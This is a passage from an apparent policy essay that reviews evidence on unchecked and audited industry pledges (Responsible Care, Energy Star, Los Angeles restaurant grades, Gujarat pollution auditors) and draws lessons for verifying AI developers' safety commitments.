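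Some promises are about capability itself, such as an agreement to develop models no faster than safety research advances. Companies can check such an agreement only by learning how capable each other's models are. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, prompt disclosure of internal progress therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, but does not guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay in disclosure. The companies in that model can change speed in response to what they learn, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and cannot make agreements. Publishing capabilities without an agreement to slow down could therefore intensify a race without bringing the benefits of restraint.

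Evidence of a particular danger should usually go first to the people who can reduce it, through a channel rivals cannot see. But customers and investors cannot reward a company for a warning they never hear about.

Secrecy can do little to hide the capabilities of models already on sale, because rivals can test them. Another approach is to make losing the race less bad. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues by having every company promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose each company pledges half and values donated money at 80 per cent of money it keeps. By the paper's formula, this reduces an enmity of 1 to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. With two teams that know each other's capabilities and *μ* = 2, the risk of disaster falls from 42 to 25 per cent. But this pledge is also voluntary,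 and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to escape it.

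## Unchecked pledges by American chemical makers and power companies

The models described so far predict that companies will often break promises that nobody checks, but they can't be used to measure how often real companies do. Some of the best evidence comes from American chemical makers. In 1989, some of them made a safety pledge that no outsider checked for more than a decade. Throughout that time, the law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could later compare companies that had made the pledge with companies that had not.

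### A pledge after Bhopal

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, according to Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). The accident also harmed other chemical companies. Insurers became wary of any business that handled chemicals, even if its work posed no danger to the public. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) cites industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

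In October 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Its members, about 180 companies that produced most of the industry's output, had to take part or leave. They promised to follow ten principles and six codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergencies. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

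The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote. It relied mainly on embarrassing the laggards at meetings of chief executives, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," because antitrust law limited its power to punish members in other ways.

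### Toxic emissions

King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical makers from 1987 to 1996. Their data cover 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of the same size and line of business in the same year.

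By this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That comparison removes permanent differences between companies, but it can detect an effect of the programme only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that members did worse is therefore weak, but there is no sign that they did better.

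The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the average yearly reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it. Another possibility is that members had less room to improve than their reported emissions indicated.

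A more basic difficulty is that companies choose whether to join. If companies that struggle to cut pollution are more likely to join, members will look worse than non-members even if the programme helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, deal with this by looking for reasons to join that are unrelated to the plant they are studying. For example, regulators in New Jersey might press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining would then cost Dow less, because it would already have to do some of the required work. If Dow joined, its plant in Louisiana would also become a member, but the pressure in New Jersey would have no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana.

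Their working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before correcting for which companies joined, member plants emitted about 20 per cent more toxic air pollution per employee than other plants. After the correction, the difference was 3 to 5 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so most of the gap came from which companies joined. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase, so any benefit was probably small.

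The two economists' final estimate, published in 2013 and based on 3,278 plants, was much worse for the programme than their earlier one. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, enough to cancel about four years of the industry's average progress. The change between the two versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure, but neither found that the pledge reduced pollution on average. A pledge could increase pollution if it satisfied regulators and campaigners who would otherwise have pressed the company to do more.

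### Serious accidents

The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Member plants had more of these accidents, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants.

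The result reverses when they account for which companies join. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. This estimate relies on a rule about hazardous air pollutants. A company already required by law to remove these pollutants gives up less by accepting the pledge's pollution code, so it is more likely to join. But equipment that cleans exhaust air does little to prevent explosions or falls, so the rule should not affect accidents directly.

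The size of the benefit is very uncertain. The main estimate, a reduction of 2.99 accidents, is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and a simpler method that matches members with similar non-members gives a reduction of 0.66. Some of the figures also conflict. In slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the estimated accident rate that member plants would have had without the programme is 4.31 for all accidents but 6.70 for the types most closely related to the programme's codes, even though the first figure should include the second.

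If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, it was probably because preventing accidents was cheaper and more profitable than cutting emissions. An accident can cost a company damages and higher insurance premiums. Managers can prevent some accidents simply by being more attentive, which the programme encouraged by making chief executives sign a yearly report and answer to their peers. Workers also have an interest in safe plants. Reducing emissions, by contrast, often requires expensive new equipment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so companies gained little by emitting less.

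Serious accidents are also hard to hide. Barnett and King found that after an average accident, which injured three or four employees, the responsible company's share price fell by about 1.4 per cent in five days. If an employee died, it fell by a further 2.6 per cent. The pledge may therefore have worked best where companies already had good reasons to keep it. The same may be true of promises by AI developers, which have their own reasons to prevent failures that customers will notice but gain less from months of testing for a rare danger.

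### Joining for cover

A company with a poor record may join a voluntary programme because membership makes it hard to tell apart from companies with better records. Economists call this adverse selection.

King and Lenox found some evidence that heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care. In 1990 its members emitted more than other companies of similar size in the same line of business, and they tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry. Membership offered such companies a kind of insurance, because after an accident they could point to it as evidence that they had followed accepted practice and cared about the environment.

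Members were also larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than non-members, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. This helps explain why some companies would pay to improve a reputation they shared with the whole industry. In the earlier model, every company had the same stake in that reputation, but a company as large as DuPont might gain enough from improving it to pay for the improvement alone.

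However, most members had not joined for the pledge. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, 126 companies already belonged to the trade association in 1988, the year before it adopted Responsible Care. They may have joined for its lobbying, which would be especially valuable to heavy polluters, and stayed when the association added the programme. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out, but King and Lenox did not find dirty companies rushing to join or clean ones rushing to leave.

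The programme did not keep out poor performers, and a customer who took membership as a sign of low emissions would have been wrong on average.

A real threat of expulsion may help. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade association programmes and found that heavy polluters were drawn to programmes that did not expel members for breaking the rules. This fits the theory, but four programmes in different industries are too few to rule out other explanations.

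The industries with such programmes are also a biased sample. Nash notes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Companies in these industries have an unusually strong need to look responsible, whether or not they change anything.

### Early and late joiners among power companies

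The date a company joins can also be revealing. In the mid-1990s, the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set up Climate Challenge, a programme in which power companies volunteered to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, with no penalties if they failed.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho's *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (2010) found no significant overall difference in emission reductions between companies that joined a voluntary programme and companies that did not. But early joiners reduced their emissions more than late joiners, whose participation was largely symbolic. The early joiners had faced more political pressure in their home states and depended more on regulators. Late joiners could share the credit for being in an established programme without doing as much.

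The programme may not have caused the early joiners' reductions, because the same political pressure might have led them to cut emissions anyway. Still, an average for all participants can hide a group that took the promise seriously. The first companies to sign the White House AI commitments also scored higher than later signers, although those scores measured only disclosure.

### When one company's accident hurts the rest

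Responsible Care was based on the assumption that chemical companies shared a reputation, and Barnett and King used share prices to test this. They identified 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed people, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme. After each accident, they measured how far the shares of other chemical companies departed from their expected value over five days. The sample included 735 companies.

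Before Bhopal, an accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average loss was about 1.1 per cent. Afterwards it was negligible. Investors therefore treated an accident at one company as bad news for the others, and Bhopal seems to have strengthened this reaction.

The improvement after 1989 came from a fall in the harm that accidents at member companies did to the rest of the industry. Before the programme, an accident at a company in the trade association did more of this harm than an accident elsewhere, but under Responsible Care the difference disappeared. The whole industry benefited, but members, who paid for the programme, had no better protection for their shares than non-members when another company had an accident.

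Under the model of a shared reputation, companies would probably leave such a programme and still benefit from it, but membership grew slightly. This may be because chemical companies are among each other's best customers, so large ones can press their suppliers to take part, though Barnett and King note that only a few anecdotes support this. Companies that left would also have lost other benefits of the trade association, such as its lobbying.

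The reason investors became calmer is less clear. Barnett and King think it was because members communicated better. Members gave thousands of plant tours, their association spent millions on advertising, and companies helped one another respond to accidents. If the programme also made plants safer, investors had good reason to worry less. If it did not, it weakened one of the penalties for accidents without reducing the danger. Companies had less to fear from each other's mistakes and less reason to demand improvements.

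The evidence on share prices is also limited. Only about 4 per cent of the observations predate Bhopal, so the first figure rests on very few accidents. Investors might also have calmed down because they were forgetting the disaster. Barnett and King checked for this and found that the time since Bhopal had no significant effect, but they could not directly observe what changed investors' minds.

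### What changed when outsiders began to check

In 1996 the association introduced voluntary reviews by other companies, but the reviewers did not look for breaches of regulations or measure emissions. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, reported in 2006 that the share of the programme that went beyond what the law required had fallen from 87 per cent in 1988 to 25 per cent in 2002. Progress had levelled off in some areas, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight.

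Academic criticism may have helped bring about reform. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that when Lenox repeated his criticism in October 2002, the trade association replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

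Members argued fiercely over whether outsiders should certify the rest of the programme. The association launched compulsory certification in 2005. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Accredited auditing firms visited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in emissions at member plants after certification began with the change at non-member plants over the same period. This removes the effects of permanent differences between the two groups, and of events such as recessions if they affect both groups equally. They found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions.

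*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. If the programme had already prevented the most easily avoided accidents, certification would also have had less effect.

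These studies can't fully separate the effect of certification from the effects of a new management system and public reporting of environmental data, which the association introduced in the same period. The association had also announced the changes in 2002, so some companies may have improved before the studies counted them as certified. That would make certification look less effective than it was.

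Certification could also have worked by driving careless companies out, and the studies may have missed this effect. In a 2013 draft of the emissions study, Vidovic and colleagues excluded plants that joined or left the programme. They also had no membership records for 2002 to 2004, when companies that disliked the coming audits had most reason to leave. The draft therefore tested whether certification improved the plants that stayed, but could not show whether it made membership a more reliable sign that a company was careful.

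Still, the most likely explanation for the disappointing results is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but did not check its emissions. A company could pass the audit and pollute as much as before. An AI audit could have the same weakness if it confirmed that a developer had a procedure for testing dangerous models but did not examine how well the developer had tested them. Auditors may also have reasons to be lenient, depending on who pays them.

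The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 plants undergo third-party audits and that members have reduced their hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of this reduction is due to the programme. Non-members were also reducing their emissions in King and Lenox's data.

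King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear power companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation limited competition between its members. It could also involve a government regulator. It twice gave its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then inspect the member itself, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

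## Energy Star labels and restaurant hygiene grades

When outside auditors began certifying American chemical companies, researchers found no clear improvement in emissions or accidents. But certification may involve checks before the certificate is granted, checks afterwards, and a result that customers can see. Two American labels help to separate the effects of these. Energy Star, a government label for energy-efficient products, was easy to see, but in 2010 the government usually granted it without checking the product. In Los Angeles County, inspectors had checked restaurants for years before 1998, when the county began giving them grades to put in their windows.

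### Invented products that earned the label

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Energy Star in 1992 and later ran it with the Department of Energy. Manufacturers choose whether to take part. A labelled product is generally 10 to 25 per cent more efficient than federal law requires. By 2009 more than 2,400 manufacturers had qualified over 40,000 models.

The Energy Star label was valuable to manufacturers because federal agencies generally had to buy products with it or a similar designation, and the government had set aside nearly $300 million for rebates on efficient appliances. Few buyers measure how much electricity their fridge uses, so efficiency is close to a credence good.

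The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested how easily a company could cheat Energy Star. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), its investigators invented four manufacturers, each with a website and a rented mailbox. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks, without a phone call or a visit. They could download the label immediately, although the programme's rules required a qualifying product first.

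The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and an air cleaner whose photograph on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it.

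Nobody noticed the alarm clock because an automated system handled the application. Officials told GAO that a person looked at an application only if its figures were unusual. The clock's figures were plausible, so probably no one had read the description. Products with unusual figures could also get the label. The investigators claimed that their dehumidifier was 20 per cent more efficient than the best one on Energy Star's list. Energy Star emailed to ask whether this was right, and gave the dehumidifier its label after the fake company said it was.

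Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an independent body. Energy Star rejected two of them, a ventilating fan and a light bulb, after finding that the required laboratory or trade body had not approved them. It approved the air cleaner on the company's word that the product met a safety standard, and it never ruled on a string of lights. Of the 16 products that needed no outside confirmation, it approved 14 and rejected none.

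This is strong evidence for checking a product before it gets a label, and for contacting the checker directly. If Energy Star had caught one fake in five, which was enough to deter cheating in an earlier example, all 14 fakes would have got through only about 4 per cent of the time. But the investigators did not choose their products at random, so that figure is only a rough guide.

Companies that found the fake manufacturers on Energy Star's website wrote to ask about buying their products, and one wanted large, recurring orders of a power adapter. A well-known label awarded without verification can therefore be worse than no label, because it directs business to companies that lie.

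GAO's test does not show how many real manufacturers lied. An invented company has no reputation to lose and no customers who might sue it. The application forms also warned that false statements to the government were a crime, which might deter a real manufacturer, although the forms cited the wrong section of the law.

### Checks on products already on sale

Energy Star's officials said in their defence that they relied on checks after products went on sale. They bought and tested some products every year, and manufacturers tested one another's products and reported any that fell short.

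There was some evidence that competitors could detect breaches of Energy Star rules. After competitors complained about LG's refrigerators, the Department of Energy reached an agreement with the company in 2008 on how to test them, and later ordered it to remove the label from some models. In January 2010 Haier agreed to repair, free of charge, four freezer models that might have used more energy than it had reported. Competitors are well placed to catch this kind of breach because they can buy a rival's freezer and measure its energy use, but AI developers cannot get a rival's internal test records by buying its product.

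GAO did not test these later checks, and could not have done so with fake products that nobody could buy. But the EPA admitted that it tested only products that sold in large numbers, and government inspectors had found that neither agency had a robust system for testing products on sale. Even a good system would let some people buy a bad product before anyone discovered the problem. That may be tolerable for a wasteful fridge, but much less so for an AI model that helped someone build a weapon.

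The EPA had begun to change the programme before GAO published its findings. Under a plan from December 2009, independent laboratories would test products in most categories before they received the label. GAO supported the plan but pointed out that Energy Star had been certifying computer monitors for 18 years without such a check.

American Action Forum's *The Competitive Effects of Energy Star* says the label now involves independent third-party certification. The think tank also cites a *New York Times* report that the EPA under Donald Trump planned to shut the programme down as part of a reorganisation. A voluntary, government-run label can lose its checks or disappear when the government's priorities change.

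### Why products cluster at the pass mark

An accurate label can still distort what companies do. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2018) found that manufacturers offer many products that only just meet Energy Star's requirement, and that they charge more for products with the label. In the American refrigerator market, the extra price matched what consumers were willing to pay, on average, for certification.

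A made-up example shows why products cluster this way. Suppose a fridge earns the label if it uses at least 20 per cent less energy than an ordinary model, and buyers will pay 30 more for a labelled fridge. The table compares the maker's profit from the label with its profit if buyers instead paid 1.5 for every percentage point of energy saved.

| Energy saved | Extra cost to the maker | Extra profit with a label | Extra profit if buyers pay for each point |
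|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| 20% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 30% | 28 | 2 | 17 |

If buyers had no information, the maker would save no energy, because it would get nothing in return. The label leads it to save 20 per cent, but it would save 30 per cent if buyers paid for each percentage point. A less skilled maker that could cheaply save 10 per cent but not 20 would do nothing under the label, because saving 10 per cent would earn it no more than saving nothing.

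Houde, in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, warns that a simple label may crowd out products of higher quality. The label does help buyers who would otherwise struggle to compare complicated products. An AI safety certificate with a single pass mark would involve the same trade-off. If it required two weeks of outside testing, it might persuade careless developers to do two weeks, but a developer that had been planning six would get no credit for the other four.

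Companies can also work on passing the test instead of improving the product. GAO reported that *Consumer Reports* and Department of Energy officials had found that manufacturers could use an appliance's computer controls to manipulate its energy test results. In 2010, refrigerators did not need an outside test. Some of the clustering among models that manufacturers certified themselves may have come from false reports, because a company whose refrigerator fell slightly short had a reason to report that it had barely passed.

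### Grades in restaurant windows

The Los Angeles grades are better evidence about labels that someone has checked. Inspectors there visited each restaurant about twice a year, usually unannounced, both before and after the county introduced the grades in 1998, so the grades mainly changed who saw the results.

| | Energy Star in 2010 | Los Angeles before 1998 | Los Angeles from 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
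| Independent check before a label or grade | For a few kinds of product | Yes, but no grade card | Yes |
| Regular checks afterwards | For products with high sales | Yes | Yes |
| Customers see the result | Yes | Only if they ask | Yes, if the restaurant posts it |

Comparing restaurants before and after 1998 can therefore show what happens when an authority publishes the results of inspections it already makes, but not how much good the inspections themselves do, because there was no group of uninspected restaurants.

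In November 1997 a local television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to introduce grade cards, and inspectors began issuing them on 16 January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card with its actual score. Each city in the county decided whether to require restaurants to display their cards. In cities that had not yet required it, restaurants received a card but did not have to display it.

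Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 of these restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The average score rose from about 75 to 90, but most of this increase came from changes in how the county calculated scores. In July 1997 the county dropped the inspector's subjective rating, which raised scores by about 8 points. Another change in March 1998 added about 2. Jin and Leslie attribute 4.4 points to the cards where restaurants had to display them, and 3.3 points where display was voluntary.

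Customers also responded to the cards, which helped solve the audience problem. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did, presumably because hardly anyone knew the score. Where restaurants had to display their cards, those with an A earned 5.7 per cent more than before, those with a B earned 0.7 per cent more, and those with a C earned 1 per cent less. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

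Reputation had already encouraged some restaurants to keep clean. In later research, Jin and Leslie found that before the grade cards, chain restaurants had better hygiene on average than other restaurants. But franchised branches, which have their own owners, tended to be dirtier than branches the chain owned, because they were free-riding on the chain's reputation.

### Inspectors who round up

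Once a grade affects a restaurant's income, an inspector may hesitate to give a bad one. Inspection scores formed a smooth curve before the grade cards, but afterwards the curve had a sharp spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A, and a much smaller one at 80.

Part of the spike could come from restaurants that did just enough to earn an A, like the manufacturers in Houde's study. Jin and Leslie think it more likely that inspectors overlooked a fault when a restaurant was a point or two short. They compare this to a professor raising the mark of a student who barely missed an A. Bribery could produce the same pattern, but they had no evidence of it, and the county carried out random follow-up inspections to discourage it.

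An A is still useful to customers despite the spike at 90, since a restaurant with an A is probably cleaner than one with a C. More widespread leniency would do greater harm. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58 per cent when the programme began to 83 per cent by 2003. Cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors could explain the rise, and it is impossible to tell which from the grades alone.

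Restaurant grades had problems outside Los Angeles too. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), the legal scholar Daniel Ho examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. Ho found grade inflation in San Diego, and found that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the grades to be reliable. In the earlier model, a lenient inspector lowers the chance of catching a bad restaurant, and an inconsistent one also raises the chance of punishing a good one.

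Some of these inspectors seem to have been lenient even though they worked for the government and did not depend on restaurants for their fees.

### The disputed effect on food poisoning

Because inspectors might have become more generous, Jin and Leslie looked for evidence that did not depend entirely on the inspectors' judgement. They found that faults in restaurant buildings, such as poor ventilation, fell by about 19 per cent. An inspector who overlooks such a fault risks having a colleague find it on the next visit.

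Jin and Leslie also counted hospital admissions for illnesses that people almost always catch from food. Admissions in Los Angeles County fell 13 per cent, from 405 in 1997 to 351 in 1998, while those in the rest of California rose 3 per cent. After further adjustments, they estimated that compulsory display of the cards reduced admissions by 20 per cent and optional display by 13 per cent. Later critics argued that the paper's own method should give about 20 per cent for optional display as well.

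Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the health result in 61 per cent of the policy debates it identified. The three researchers had also taken the result for granted. They began to doubt it while designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, when they calculated that chance variation in hospital admissions would make even a 20 per cent drop hard to detect.

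They collected hospital records for 1983 to 2009, where the original study had covered only 1995 to 1999, and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The longer records showed a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked around 1994. Its main source seems to have been a single egg farm. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and cases then fell across the region. The table shows salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

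| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the year the cards appeared, cases fell by 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by 41 per cent in Orange County. The original study had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which had no outbreak. It therefore attributed to the cards a decline that was due to the end of the outbreak.

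Ho and colleagues confirmed this with a placebo test. They applied the original method to the other counties of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had, but the estimated effect was still a reduction in admissions of about a quarter, similar to the estimate for Los Angeles with their data.

The statistical model also relied on a false assumption. It compared food poisoning with other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, that restaurant hygiene should not affect, and assumed that both followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Food poisoning was actually falling there while the other illnesses were increasing, so the model underestimated how much food poisoning would have fallen in Los Angeles without the cards.

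When Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared. Using data from 1993 to 2009, their best estimate is that compulsory display raised admissions by 3 per cent. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 14 per cent to a rise of about 23 per cent, so the cards might still have had a modest benefit that researchers cannot detect in hospital records.

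Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They accepted that the fall did not differ significantly from the one in the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards' benefits might have spread to neighbouring counties.

This is possible but unlikely, as Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) explain in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and few people in San Diego regularly eat in Los Angeles, 120 miles away. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread slowly. But admissions fell everywhere at about the same time, and the decline had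 begun years before the first card. Both sides now agree that the effect of the cards is hard to isolate, partly because the television report and the political pressure that followed could also have changed restaurants' behaviour.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. There is still good evidence that customers reward a grade they can see, and the fall in building faults suggests that some restaurants made real improvements. But there is no reliable evidence that fewer people fell ill. Similarly, a published AI safety rating could change which developers customers choose, and even improve the developers' scores, without making a serious accident less likely.

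### When restaurants can hide their grades

Economists have a theory of why companies might publish their results voluntarily. Suppose four restaurants have hygiene scores of 95, 85, 75 and 65, and customers assume that any restaurant that doesn't post its score has the average, 80. The two best restaurants will post their scores to show that they are above average. Customers then expect the other two to average 70, so the one with 75 posts its score as well. Only the worst restaurant has nothing to gain from posting, and customers can infer that it has the lowest score because it is the only one that hasn't posted.

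In Los Angeles, restaurant hygiene scores rose almost as much in cities where displaying the grade was optional as in cities where it was compulsory. Jin and Leslie warn against relying on this apparent support for the theory, because restaurants in the optional cities may have been preparing for a compulsory rule they expected soon. Most of those cities did adopt one within the year.

The revenue figures fit the theory less well. Where display was optional, restaurants with an A earned 3.3 per cent more than before, but the change in revenue for those with a B was not significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers were confused. News reports had said restaurants had to display their cards, so people who saw no card may have thought the inspector had not come yet, which would have let a restaurant hide a B without arousing suspicion.

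In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona began letting restaurants choose whether to make their hygiene grades public, though inspections remained compulsory. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study by Jin, Leslie and three colleagues, found that restaurants agreed to post their grades online after only 58 per cent of inspections. Many of the very best restaurants chose not to disclose theirs, according to the American Economic Association's account of the study. The researchers' preferred explanation is that these restaurants were confident enough not to need a grade card, while weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants used theirs to stand out.

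When publishing an audit is optional, customers can infer little about quality from a developer's silence. A developer that declines to publish one might have failed it, or might think its reputation is already good enough. Compulsory publication would remove that ambiguity only for customers who knew about the rule.

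## Who pays the auditor: Indian factories and global suppliers

Unlike the restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles, an auditor that a company chooses and pays has a financial reason to be lenient, because the company might drop it after a bad report. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors gain more by reporting truthfully.

### How factories in Gujarat bought good reports

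In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the scheme that the experiment covered, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. This was despite rules that barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors that filed false reports. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were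 probably not taking all the measurements.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent engineering colleges to measure pollution again at some of the same plants. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were. The auditors had also reported that 73 per cent of plants were just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range.

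If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would have clustered just below the limit too, but they did not. Some very clean plants also got audit readings just under the limit, perhaps because inventing an unremarkable number cost less than taking a real measurement.

### Making honesty pay

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

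- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- The engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' plant readings. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

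The table shows the results for all pollutants near the end of the second year, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Highest possible detection probability (*d*) per reading | 0.35 | 0.86 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. The figures for *d* are upper limits because some of the violations auditors reported may have been false alarms, and the false alarm rate, *f*, cannot be calculated from these averages. If *f* was zero in both systems, the earlier formula implies that compliance was worthwhile under the old system only if a company's total loss from being caught was at least 2.9 times the cost of compliance. Under the new system, the loss had to be at least 1.2 times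 that cost.

The same audit firms reported differently under the two systems, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied if the plant was in the new system.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The changes probably depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks. Paying for accuracy seems to have helped, since the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when it began. But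 it began at every plant in the new system at once, so something else might have caused the jump.

### Cleaner plants, but few more that complied

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

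Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which stood to lose the most from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power over 70 per cent of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. The new system raised *d* for both kinds of plant, but those only slightly over the limit still faced only a small expected penalty.

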